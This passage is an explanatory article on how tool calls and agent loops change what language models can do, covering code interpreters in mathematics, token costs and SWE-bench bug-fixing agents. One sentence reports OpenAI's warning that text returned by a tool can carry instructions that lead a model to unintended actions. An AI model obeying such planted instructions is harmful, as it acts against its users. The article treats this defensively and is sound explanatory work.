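# Chat and agentic use of language models: what tools and code execution change

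## From a single reply to a loop of actions

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text the model produces for a given input. People use these models in two main ways. In chat use, a person sends a message and the model replies in text, without taking actions or receiving outside results in between. In agentic use, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and continues until it judges the task finished. The same model can be used both ways, and people who have seen only one of these uses often disagree about what language models can do.

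### Text in, text out

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt, or input text, into tokens, the model produces output tokens one at a time, and the software converts those back into text. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output so far. If a reply contains the words "the total is", the model produces the number after them the same way it produces every other word, without running a calculator.

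The model retains nothing between calls. The Educated Guesswork blog post *Let's build a tool-using agent* demonstrates this with a chatbot that sends the model only the latest message. The writer types that his shirt is blue, then asks what colour it is, and the model replies that it cannot see what he is wearing. When the program resends the whole conversation with every message, the model answers correctly. In pure chat use, then, a model works only from its parameters, which stopped changing when training ended, and the conversation so far. Neither contains yesterday's news or a file on the user's computer.

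### The tool call and the loop

A tool call is structured text in which the model asks surrounding software to do something and return the result. Engineers call that software the harness. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, define it as the layer of tools, memory, permission limits and execution loops that turns "a stateless model into a functional agent". One call takes four steps:

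1. The harness adds a description of each available tool to the prompt: its name, what it does and what inputs it needs.
2. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance the tool name "read_temperature" with the location "living room".
3. The harness recognises the request and runs the corresponding function instead of showing the text to the user.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

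*Large Language Models Part V*, a set of University of Delaware course notes, states that "The model never executes code." When a tool is called, the model receives only the text that the tool returns. In the Educated Guesswork demonstration, the temperature function had no thermometer and always returned 25, so the model reported a temperature of 25°C. In another run, a small model called the heating tool, received an empty result, and then replied that it had no way to control the heating.

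Repeating the four steps gives the agent loop:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's message
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    result = harness runs the tool call
    add result to context
```

The loop stops when the model writes an ordinary message, which may be an answer or a question to the user. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that point. Those calls can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues, which may lose a detail that matters later.

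The loop is not limited to one kind of product, and a single conversation can contain both chat and agentic use. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, it was little more than a web page in front of a model, but current chat products also call tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 in the Chat tab can begin an answer while it is still using tools, and the Pro version can run several agents in parallel on parts of one task. OpenAI also offers a separate tab, Work, for longer tasks. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) tried to find out by experiment what Work had that Chat lacked. His list included code execution with internet access, a full browser and files that persist between sessions. OpenAI advised using Chat for answers and short drafts, and Work for tasks with a clear outcome. Willison found this advice almost useless because he had used Chat for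 all of those things for years. In *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*, Mangalam (2026) reported that by November 2026 the company was planning to merge the two tabs.

### One question, worked both ways

In a hypothetical case, a user keeps forty invoices in a spreadsheet, sees a total that looks too low, and asks why it is wrong.

In a single reply, the model can list the usual causes and explain how to check for each. The formula may stop short of the last rows, some amounts may be stored as text so that the spreadsheet skips them, or someone may have mistyped a figure. This advice is useful, and the true cause is probably on the list, but the model can't tell which one it is. If the user pastes in all forty rows, the model can try to add them up itself, but it can't see the formula unless the user pastes that too. The user also still has to fix the spreadsheet.

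An agent with access to the file might proceed like this:

| Action | Result added to the context |
|---|---|
| Inspect the sheet | Forty invoices in rows 2 to 41, amounts in column D |
| Read the total cell | The formula adds rows 2 to 38 and shows 18,240.00 |
| Run a short script that converts every amount to a number and adds them | 19,915.00 |
| Save a backup, extend the formula to row 41, recalculate | 19,065.00 |
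| Search column D for amounts stored as text | One, in row 17: 850.00 |
| Convert that cell to a number, recalculate | 19,915.00 |

The agent then writes a closing message that names the two errors and the cells it changed. The errors were three missing rows worth 825.00 and one skipped amount of 850.00, and the obvious repair fixed only one of them.

### What the loop can add

The script did the computation exactly. Fu and colleagues describe language models as often good at proposing steps of reasoning but unreliable at carrying out arithmetic and logic purely in text. The remedy is to have the model write the procedure and the harness execute it. In a classroom exercise from the University of Delaware, a model asked to add 247 and 863 writes a call to an addition function, receives 1110 and reports it. A strong current model can do a sum that small without help, but exact execution is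 useful over thousands of rows. It doesn't guarantee that the procedure is correct, since a script can add the wrong column without making an arithmetic error.

Opening the file gave the model new information. The formula in the total cell was not in any training data and the user had not mentioned it, so the model could not have worked it out by reasoning. A web search similarly gives the model information about events after its training ended.

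The agent also got feedback on its own work. After the first repair, the total was 19,065.00, but the script had given 19,915.00, so the agent looked for a second fault. A model limited to a single reply stops at its first diagnosis and leaves the user to discover the gap. However, feedback is limited by what the check can detect. The final match between script and formula proves that the formula adds every amount in the column, but it would not reveal an invoice entered twice, because both totals would include the duplicate.

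Finally, the loop can make lasting changes to files or systems. The user ends up with a corrected spreadsheet instead of instructions for correcting it. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine, while its closing message does little more than signal that the work is over. Mistaken actions can also have lasting effects. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* already advised developers to ask for the user's confirmation before a model sends an email or makes a purchase. It also warned that text returned by a tool can contain instructions that cause a model to take unintended actions.

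### Where the idea came from

The early systems had only some of these abilities, which makes it easier to see what each ability contributes. Their scores are too old to be a good guide to current models.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser. At each step, the harness gave the model the question and a written summary of the current page, and the model issued one command, such as a search, a click or a scroll. The cycle then repeated with a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps. Ordinary writing doesn't contain such commands, so the team first collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time.

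A year later, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built a similar loop in *ReAct* without special training. They put a handful of worked examples into the prompt of Google's PaLM model, which then alternated between writing a thought, taking an action and receiving an observation, using a simple Wikipedia search. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step in text but "is not grounded in the external world". The loop scored higher on Fever, a test of fact-checking (60.9% against 56.3%), but lower on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of HotpotQA attempts, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought prompting and none of the loop's. But the loop failed more often through poor reasoning, sometimes by repeating the same step, and 23% of its failures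 followed a search that returned nothing useful.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) separates unusually clearly the gain due to a tool from the gain due to training a model to use it. The researchers had a model insert calls to a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, a version trained on the same kind of text without any calls scored 9.6%. The version trained with calls scored 14.8% with the tools switched off and 40.4% with them on, so most of the improvement came from the calculator and a smaller part from training. However, the system made at most one call per question and could not feed one tool's output into another or refine a search that had gone badly, so it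 had hardly any feedback to work with.

Function calling, which OpenAI released in June 2023, turned the idea into a standard product feature. Developers describe their functions in a fixed format, the model returns the name and inputs of the function to call, and the developer's code runs the function. Willison called it at the time "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". A function can send an email as well as look up the weather, so any developer could now let a model's output change something outside the conversation.

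### The cost of the loop

A fifth difference is that agents usually use far more computation than single replies, which complicates almost every comparison between them. The main cause is rereading. As *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, each call to the model receives the whole conversation so far. If the first prompt has P tokens and every step adds d more, then n calls process nP + dn(n − 1)/2 input tokens. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, 1,000 more per step and 50 calls, the total is about 1.3 million, although the conversation never exceeds 52,000. Providers can store and reuse the work already done on earlier text, which greatly reduces the computation but not the number of tokens.

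Estimates of how many more tokens agents use than chats vary enormously. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quoted in June 2025, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and systems of several agents use about 15 times as many. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used roughly 1,200 times the tokens of a coding chat with several exchanges, and 3,500 times those of a single-reply coding puzzle. Those agents were fixing bugs in real software projects, a much bigger job than the chats or the puzzles, so the ratios don't show how many more tokens the same question would take with tools.

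More computation can raise scores even without tools. In the ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues also had the model reason through each question 21 times without Wikipedia and took the most common answer. This scored 33.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 27.4% for the tool-using loop, and 60.4% on Fever, which removed nearly all of the loop's lead there. Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT write 64 answers and kept the one rated highest by a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences. Judges preferred the selected answer to a single attempt 68% of the time, though the same browser was available for both.

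Spending more doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on each problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agent repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. An experiment meant to isolate the effect of tools has to give both sides a similar budget, or at least report what each side spent.

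### Attempts, scores and training

Because models can try a task more than once, researchers report success in two forms. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 20% chance per attempt becomes about 89% over ten. An average over many tasks may not rise this way. A model that solves the same fifth of the tasks on every attempt and none of the others has a pass@1 of 20%, and its pass@10 is also 20%.

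A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A verifier is a program that checks whether, or to what extent, a result is correct. Software tests are the most common example, and the script that recomputed the invoice total was a rough one.

Verifiers are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, with all its tool calls and results, is called a rollout. A score from a verifier, such as the share of tests passed, is called a verifiable reward. Where no verifier exists, developers can use a reward model instead, as in WebGPT. In WebGPT's experiments, judges preferred the version trained with reinforcement learning in 58% of comparisons with the version that had only imitated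 people. This was a smaller gain than picking the best of 64 answers had produced.

Transfer is improvement on a kind of task that was absent from training. For example, a model trained only on software tests would show transfer if it became better at drafting contracts. Success on new software faults after training on other software faults does not count. Giving a model a calculator does not count either, since the parameters stay the same and the benefit disappears when the calculator is removed.

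## Mathematics with and without a Python interpreter

A Python interpreter runs programs written in Python. It lets a language model do far more than a calculator would, since a short program can repeat a step a million times, search through every case or test a guess. Mathematics is convenient for measuring the benefit because a problem usually states everything needed to solve it, so the interpreter adds computation and feedback but few new facts. A verifier can also compare the final answer with the known one.

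### A short recipe with a long answer

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The other n − 1 disks have to move to the middle peg before the largest can move, and then move again to go on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

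The same reasoning fits into a program of ten lines:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    yield from hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
    yield n, start, goal
    yield from hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)

with open("moves.txt", "w") as f:
    for disk, a, b in hanoi(20, 0, 2, 1):
        f.write(f"{disk} {a} {b}\n")
```

For a different number of disks, only the 20 has to change. The program saves tokens, but it still has to generate every move, so its running time grows with the number of moves. At a million moves per second, twenty disks take about a second, forty take nearly thirteen days and sixty-four take more than half a million years. If the program printed its million moves, the harness would add them to the model's context, where they would take up more than ten million tokens. The program above instead writes them to a file of about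 six megabytes, which another program can check.

### Apple's experiment and the objections

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others, without tools, to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size, allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and checked every move with a simulator. The models solved small towers, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more disks solved none. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models solved none, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

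Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had partly measured how much a model can write. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a complete answer for 12 or 13 disks at most. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate a reliable success rate. Lawsen also found a clear mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team had counted every failure to solve it against the models.

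The length limit can explain failure at thirteen disks but not at eight, where the full list of 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first illegal move typically comes at around move 40 of 255, which is a mistake regardless of how the model would have handled the length. They accepted the point about River Crossing and dropped the larger puzzles, but noted that models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

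Another explanation is that small errors add up. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes m moves with probability p^m. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that even 99.99% accuracy per move gives only a 44% chance of finishing the 8,191 moves for thirteen disks. Under the same formula, success rates can collapse with far fewer disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. With that accuracy, it would solve about 43% at seven disks and 3% at nine. A low, steady error rate can therefore cause a sudden drop, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But the error rate was probably not steady, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks yet went wrong before move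 50 with twelve.

Much of the dispute is about what the test should measure. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, and compared the models to a student who has to integrate by hand in an exam even though software could do it. Excluding tools is a reasonable way to study what a model can do in text alone, but someone who needs the list of moves needs to know what the model can do with an interpreter.

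### Writing a program and running it

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, repeated the puzzles with and without Python on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen 3, giving each model five attempts per puzzle size. At nine, eleven and thirteen disks, every model failed all five attempts in text but succeeded in all five when it wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it.

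Two other versions of the test help explain this. In one, the model wrote out the procedure as code and then had to trace it itself, and no model succeeded with nine or more disks. In the other, the model could spread its answer over up to five outputs and keep notes in between, which relaxed the length limit, and again none succeeded. By contrast, the models succeeded when something else executed the program.

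The other results are less convincing. In Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces must swap sides along a row, every attempt failed both with and without Python, even with three pieces per side. That puzzle takes 15 moves, and a simple program that tries all possibilities can solve it. The test ran each program once and treated its output as the answer, so a model could not see and fix errors in its program. In River Crossing, the researchers report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python succeeded four times out of five at every size up to thirteen pairs. They say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which make the larger puzzles impossible, so either the checker or their description of the setup must be wrong.

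A small case study by Khan and colleagues shows how running code can help a model correct its mistakes. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and in some attempts declared this solvable puzzle impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved it by searching all possible states. The researchers then tried twenty pairs and a boat that holds four, which is too large for an exhaustive search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and presented the invalid result without using Python to check it. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but the model simulated it, found the violation, and switched to a method that worked.

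*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) credits reasoning with a code interpreter to two papers from 2023. One of them, by Gao and colleagues, introduced program-aided language models (PAL), in which the model turns a word problem into a short program and the interpreter computes the answer. Gao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Codex model on school math problems after replacing the numbers with much larger ones. Its accuracy fell from about 66% to little more than 20% when it reasoned in text, but only from 72% to about 61% when it wrote programs. Only the numbers had changed, so most of the fall in text came from arithmetic.

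### A proof that tools add something

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that an interpreter extends what a model can do, beyond making it faster or more accurate. They start from a model's support, the set of outputs with a nonzero probability for a given prompt. This set is too large to be informative, because a language model usually gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of tokens. They therefore use the empirical support, which contains only the outputs whose probability is at least a threshold ε.

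The proof compares a model that has a tool with the same model working in text alone. The tool model can ignore its tool, so it can still produce whatever the text model can. To show that it can also do more, Lin and Xu imagine a problem whose solution includes the value H(x), where H is a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. The tool model calls H and copies down the result. The text model can only guess, and it guesses correctly with probability 2^−m. If the tool model produces a correct solution with probability p, the text model produces the same solution with probability p × 2^−m. For a large enough m, a threshold ε fits between the two probabilities, so the solution belongs to the empirical support of the tool model only. With 256 bits, the text model's chance is smaller by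 a factor of about 10^77.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the idealised function. Lin and Xu mention SHA-256, which programmers use to produce digital fingerprints of files, as a practical counterpart. But SHA-256 is a published procedure, so a text-only model could in principle carry it out step by step, which would be long and error-prone but would not be guessing. The proof fits better where a tool returns information that the model can't derive, such as the contents of a file, and Lin and Xu informally extend it to web search. For computation, it shows that a gap exists for some specially constructed problems, but not how large the gap is on an ordinary exam, where few questions contain anything like a random oracle.

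### The token budget

Lin and Xu's other argument is closer to the Tower of Hanoi. They group solutions that use the same algorithm and call each group a strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out within B tokens, counting the prompt, everything the model writes and everything that passes to and from the tool. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and a loop that checks a billion takes about as many. A model that checks them in text has to write something for each number. For any budget, there is therefore a problem size that is too large for the text version but not for the program.

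This explains much more about real use than the random oracle does, but it is also limited, because the theorem is about strategies and a problem may have several. Much of mathematics consists of finding shorter ones. For example, a program can add the whole numbers from 1 to ten million in a loop, but a text-only model can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line.

The budget applies to each run, and a harness can divide a task among many runs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each model call dealt with one move. The harness discarded answers that showed signs of error and collected votes on each move until one answer led by a set number of votes, k. If each vote is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and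 all wrong votes agree, then with k = 4 the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions, which gives a 99% chance of getting all million moves right. Models can therefore carry out very long procedures without handing the whole job to a program, but this one takes at least a million calls, compared with one call for the ten-line program.

### The experiment with Qwen3-8B

Lin and Xu tested how much the interpreter helps on ordinary hard problems. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, letting it run Python as it reasoned. They then compared it with plain Qwen3-8B, working in text, on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Each model made 256 attempts per problem, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

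| Attempts per problem (k) | Solved at least once, text only | Solved at least once, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| 64 | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

One attempt with Python solved about as many problems as eight attempts in text, and eight attempts with Python solved about as many as 256 in text. Over all 256 attempts, the tool model solved 79 problems (15.4% of the whole set) that the text model never solved, and failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text model did solve. Although a model with a tool can always ignore it, these losses suggest that training may make the model less likely to find a solution that it used to find in text.

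Lin and Xu also ran both models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. On the 2025 problems, the tool model scored 68.4% with one attempt and the text model scored 51.8%. With 256 attempts, the scores were 96.7% and 86.7%, but the exam has only 30 problems, so this gap is a difference of three problems.

The interpreter also helped on problems that are not really programming exercises. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each of the 512 problems by how well it suits computation, from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (directly solvable with a textbook algorithm). The tool model's advantage was largest on problems with high ratings, but it was still about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts on those rated 2.5 or below.

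These figures do not isolate the interpreter's effect, because the tool model had received extra reinforcement learning and the text model in the comparison had not. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model in the same way, but they reported only its average accuracy and left it out of the comparison over many attempts. They cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning on text improved the first attempt but did not increase, and sometimes reduced, the number of problems solved over many attempts. If that holds here, training alone would not explain the gain at 256 attempts. But researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities, and including the text-only model in the comparison would have been a much more direct test of what caused the gain.

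The length limit also matters. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, limited Qwen3-8B to 10,000 tokens and measured 44.6% on the 2024 AIME. Lin and Xu allowed the same model 16,384 tokens and measured 63.3%. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, but even 16,384 tokens were probably too few for the model without the interpreter, and a higher limit might have reduced the interpreter's advantage.

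### The same model with and without the tool

In a cleaner comparison, Bai, Min and colleagues changed only the prompt given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. One prompt had the model reason in text, and the other let it write code and see the results. With code, it solved considerably more problems over many attempts on all four problem sets. Further training with the interpreter made the model depend on it, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers took the interpreter away.

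For a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, code helped more on the two harder sets of problems than on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 75.0% in text to 78.8% with code, but it rose from 8.1% to 25.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 3.4% to 18.4% on the olympiad problems of OlymMATH. By subject, code helped substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but barely at all in geometry, where the difficulty often lies in setting up the figure correctly before there is anything to compute.

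The answers written with code were also much shorter. The model that Bai, Min and colleagues trained with the interpreter averaged 34.4% over three exams and used about 1,700 tokens per answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a text-only model of similar size, averaged 44.7% and used about 13,800. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, but it shows that a small model can score higher with text alone if it uses about eight times as many tokens.

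### How models use code

Lin and Xu read the outputs of their tool model and describe three patterns. In the first, the model does mathematics in text until a program can finish the problem. One problem was to count the pairs (m, n), both at most 100, for which there is a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b inside a circle of radius a + b. The model derived an equation that each valid pair has to satisfy, wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs, and answered 940.

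The model may also use code to explore. In a problem about the largest number with a certain property, it guessed √3 from a simple case, computed several other cases numerically to test the guess, and then returned to algebra for a general argument. Lin and Xu argue that exploration, with its many false starts, would take far too many tokens in text. Exploring with code may explain why the tool helped on problems that look unsuitable for computation. In the remaining pattern, the model uses code for a tedious calculation, such as finding the coordinates of points in a triangle.

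In the polygon example, the program looked for a solution by checking whether a function changed sign between the two ends of an interval. This test can miss solutions when the function crosses zero twice, and the model didn't prove that this couldn't happen. If a verifier compares only the final number, the exam score doesn't distinguish such an answer from a proved one.

Code that runs without errors can mislead a model because there is no error message to signal that something is wrong. Bai, Min and colleagues found that 36.0% of 615 wrong answers contained only code that had run successfully, while 39.4% of 345 correct answers contained at least one piece of code that had failed.

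Models can also rely too little on their tools. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often worked through long calculations in text before turning to Python, and then rechecked Python's arithmetic the same way. The researchers inserted remarks into 30 worked solutions where this happened, for example that the calculation looked tedious and that code would simplify it. The remarks discouraged rechecking the arithmetic but not checking the program's logic. Training on those examples, followed by further training on successful attempts, reduced token use by about 30% in a model with 32 billion parameters and about 50% in one with 1.5 billion.

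Using code more often does not necessarily improve accuracy. Lin and Xu adjusted training to reward earlier calls to the interpreter. The first call then came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed about the same.

In 2026, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for habits that distinguish models that use an interpreter well. They gave three models of similar size a set of symbolic problems that included mathematics, logic and planning. The strongest, Qwen3-8B, solved 66.5% of them, and the others solved 36.2% and 10.3%. Qwen3-8B checked intermediate results in nearly all of its answers, and in 44% it abandoned an approach that wasn't working and tried another. The weaker models switched approaches in only 9% and 7% of their answers.

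This is a correlation, and attempts to use it to improve models had mixed results. The researchers rewrote training examples to show the good habits more clearly. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 49.5% on three mathematics tests with the rewritten examples and 44.7% without them, but Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6% with them and 74.0% without. The researchers suspect that the new examples disrupted ways of reasoning that Qwen3-8B had already learned. They also tried forcing models to continue with a word such as "let" or "check" when they were about to stop thinking. With "let", Qwen3-8B improved slightly in mathematics and optimisation but did worse on search problems, and a smaller version of the model lost accuracy in mathematics.

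### How far text alone can go

The best evidence that a model can do difficult mathematics without an interpreter comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model worked without tools or internet access, and both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language. An interpreter would have helped less than it does on the AIME, because the Olympiad requires complete proofs and its problem setters try to choose questions that brute computation won't settle. Still, the result shows that models don't always need code to reason through hard problems. Google's system did use more computation than writing out a single solution would take, because, by Google's description, it explored many lines of thought in parallel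 before settling on an answer.

Results are similar for smaller models. In a comparison by Li and colleagues over five sets of problems, QwQ-32B, a text-only model, averaged 82.2%, and the best tool-using model of the same size averaged 81.8%. But on the 2024 AIME, one of their tool-using models reached about the same accuracy as QwQ-32B with roughly 7,000 tokens instead of 14,000. When text reasoning is strong enough, an interpreter may do more to reduce the number of tokens than to improve accuracy.

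Scores from the laboratories also show a benefit from tools. When OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, it reported 92.7% on that year's AIME without tools and 99.5% with Python. By December 2025, it reported 100% for GPT-5.2 without tools, so the AIME can no longer measure how much an interpreter helps the strongest models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, GPT-5.2 scored 34.5% without tools and 45.5% with them. Those tools included web search as well as Python, so the 11-point gain combines the benefit of looking things up with the benefit of computing.

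## Fixing software bugs: one answer or work inside the repository

A bug report, unlike a typical mathematics problem, leaves out most of the facts needed to solve it. It describes what went wrong for one user, often without naming the faulty part of the program, and the code may be hundreds of thousands of lines long. To fix the bug, a model first has to find and read the relevant code. It can then run the code to check whether a fix works.

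### What a SWE-bench task contains

Researchers usually measure this ability with SWE-bench or one of its successors. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each project has a repository that holds its files, and users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer who has solved an issue submits the changes as a pull request, often with new tests. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and ran without installation errors.

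For each task, the model gets the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it was before the fix. The average repository has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, while the programmers' fixes changed an average of 33 lines. The model has to produce a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add.

Software then applies the patch and runs two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the programmers' fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. They come from the pull request, and the model doesn't see them. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Many of them are already in the repository, where an agent can run them. The patch succeeds only if every test passes. Tests sometimes accept a bad fix or reject a good one, but they let researchers score thousands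 of attempts automatically.

Two smaller sets appear in many experiments. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, mostly self-contained bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people checked for unclear descriptions and faulty tests.

### The same model with one reply and with a loop

The repositories were far too large for a prompt, so Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard search method that ranks files by the words they share with the issue. They put the top files into the prompt, and the model wrote a patch in a single reply. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the tasks this way. A few months later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) put the same model in a loop where it could search, read and edit files and run programs. It solved 12.47%, or 286 tasks. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 3.79% to 10.46%. These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because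 only the way of working changed.

The single reply failed partly because the search missed the right files, but the model still failed on most tasks when it was given them. In almost half the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed changing, with room for 27,000 tokens of code. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the files that the programmers had changed, Claude 2's score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Cutting those files down to the lines around the change raised the score to 5.9%.

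Another problem was that patches have to follow strict formatting rules, and the evaluation software could apply only 26.9% of those that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in a single reply. But even if all of them had applied, and had succeeded as often as those that did apply, the score would still have been about 5%.

Yang and colleagues report that the loop also cost more, averaging $1.59 per solved task compared with $0.13 for a single reply. Unsuccessful runs in the loop cost more than successful ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain spending the extra money without a loop would have produced.

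### One successful run

Pylint is a program that checks Python code. Among other things, it can warn about comments that start with certain tags, which the user lists in an option called "--notes". One SWE-bench issue reported that pylint ignored tags made up entirely of punctuation, such as "???". GPT-4 Turbo fixed this in SWE-agent with 13 commands:

| Action | Result | What the agent gained |
|---|---|---|
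| Create a file with two comments, tagged "YES" and "???", and run pylint on it | A warning for "YES" only | Information: the bug is real, and this file reproduces it |
| Search the repository for "--notes", twice | The same error both times, because the search program mistook the text for one of its own options | Feedback: the search command is wrong |
| Search for "notes" | 24 matches in 11 files, nine of them in misc.py | Information: where to look |
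| Open misc.py and scroll down | The pattern that recognises tags ends in `\b` | Information: the likely cause |
| Replace `\b` with a different ending | No syntax errors, and a view of the edited lines | Feedback: the edit is valid Python |
| Run pylint on the test file again | Warnings for both tags | Feedback: the fix works on the reported case |
| Delete the test file and submit the patch | The hidden tests pass | Nothing, since the agent doesn't see this result |

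The code `\b` matches the edge of a word, where a letter or digit meets some other character. There is no such edge between a question mark and a colon, so the pattern could never match "???:". A model could have explained this in a single reply if someone had pasted in the right lines. The loop mainly helped by finding those lines in a large repository. Feedback doesn't always help immediately. In this run, the agent repeated its failed search word for word before trying another. It also submitted its change without running pylint's existing tests to check whether anything else had broken.

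This agent's first edit worked, but according to Yang and colleagues, the first edit usually doesn't. From about the fifth step on, the most common actions were editing a file and running Python, and agents often alternated between the two for several rounds. Sometimes a change to one function caused an error in another that called it, and the error message led the agent to read code it hadn't looked at before.

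Successful runs tended to be shorter, however, with a median of 12 steps compared with an average of 21 for unsuccessful runs. In one failed run, the agent reproduced a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, and found the relevant section of code, but then scrolled through the long file until its $4 budget ran out.

### Designing tools for a model

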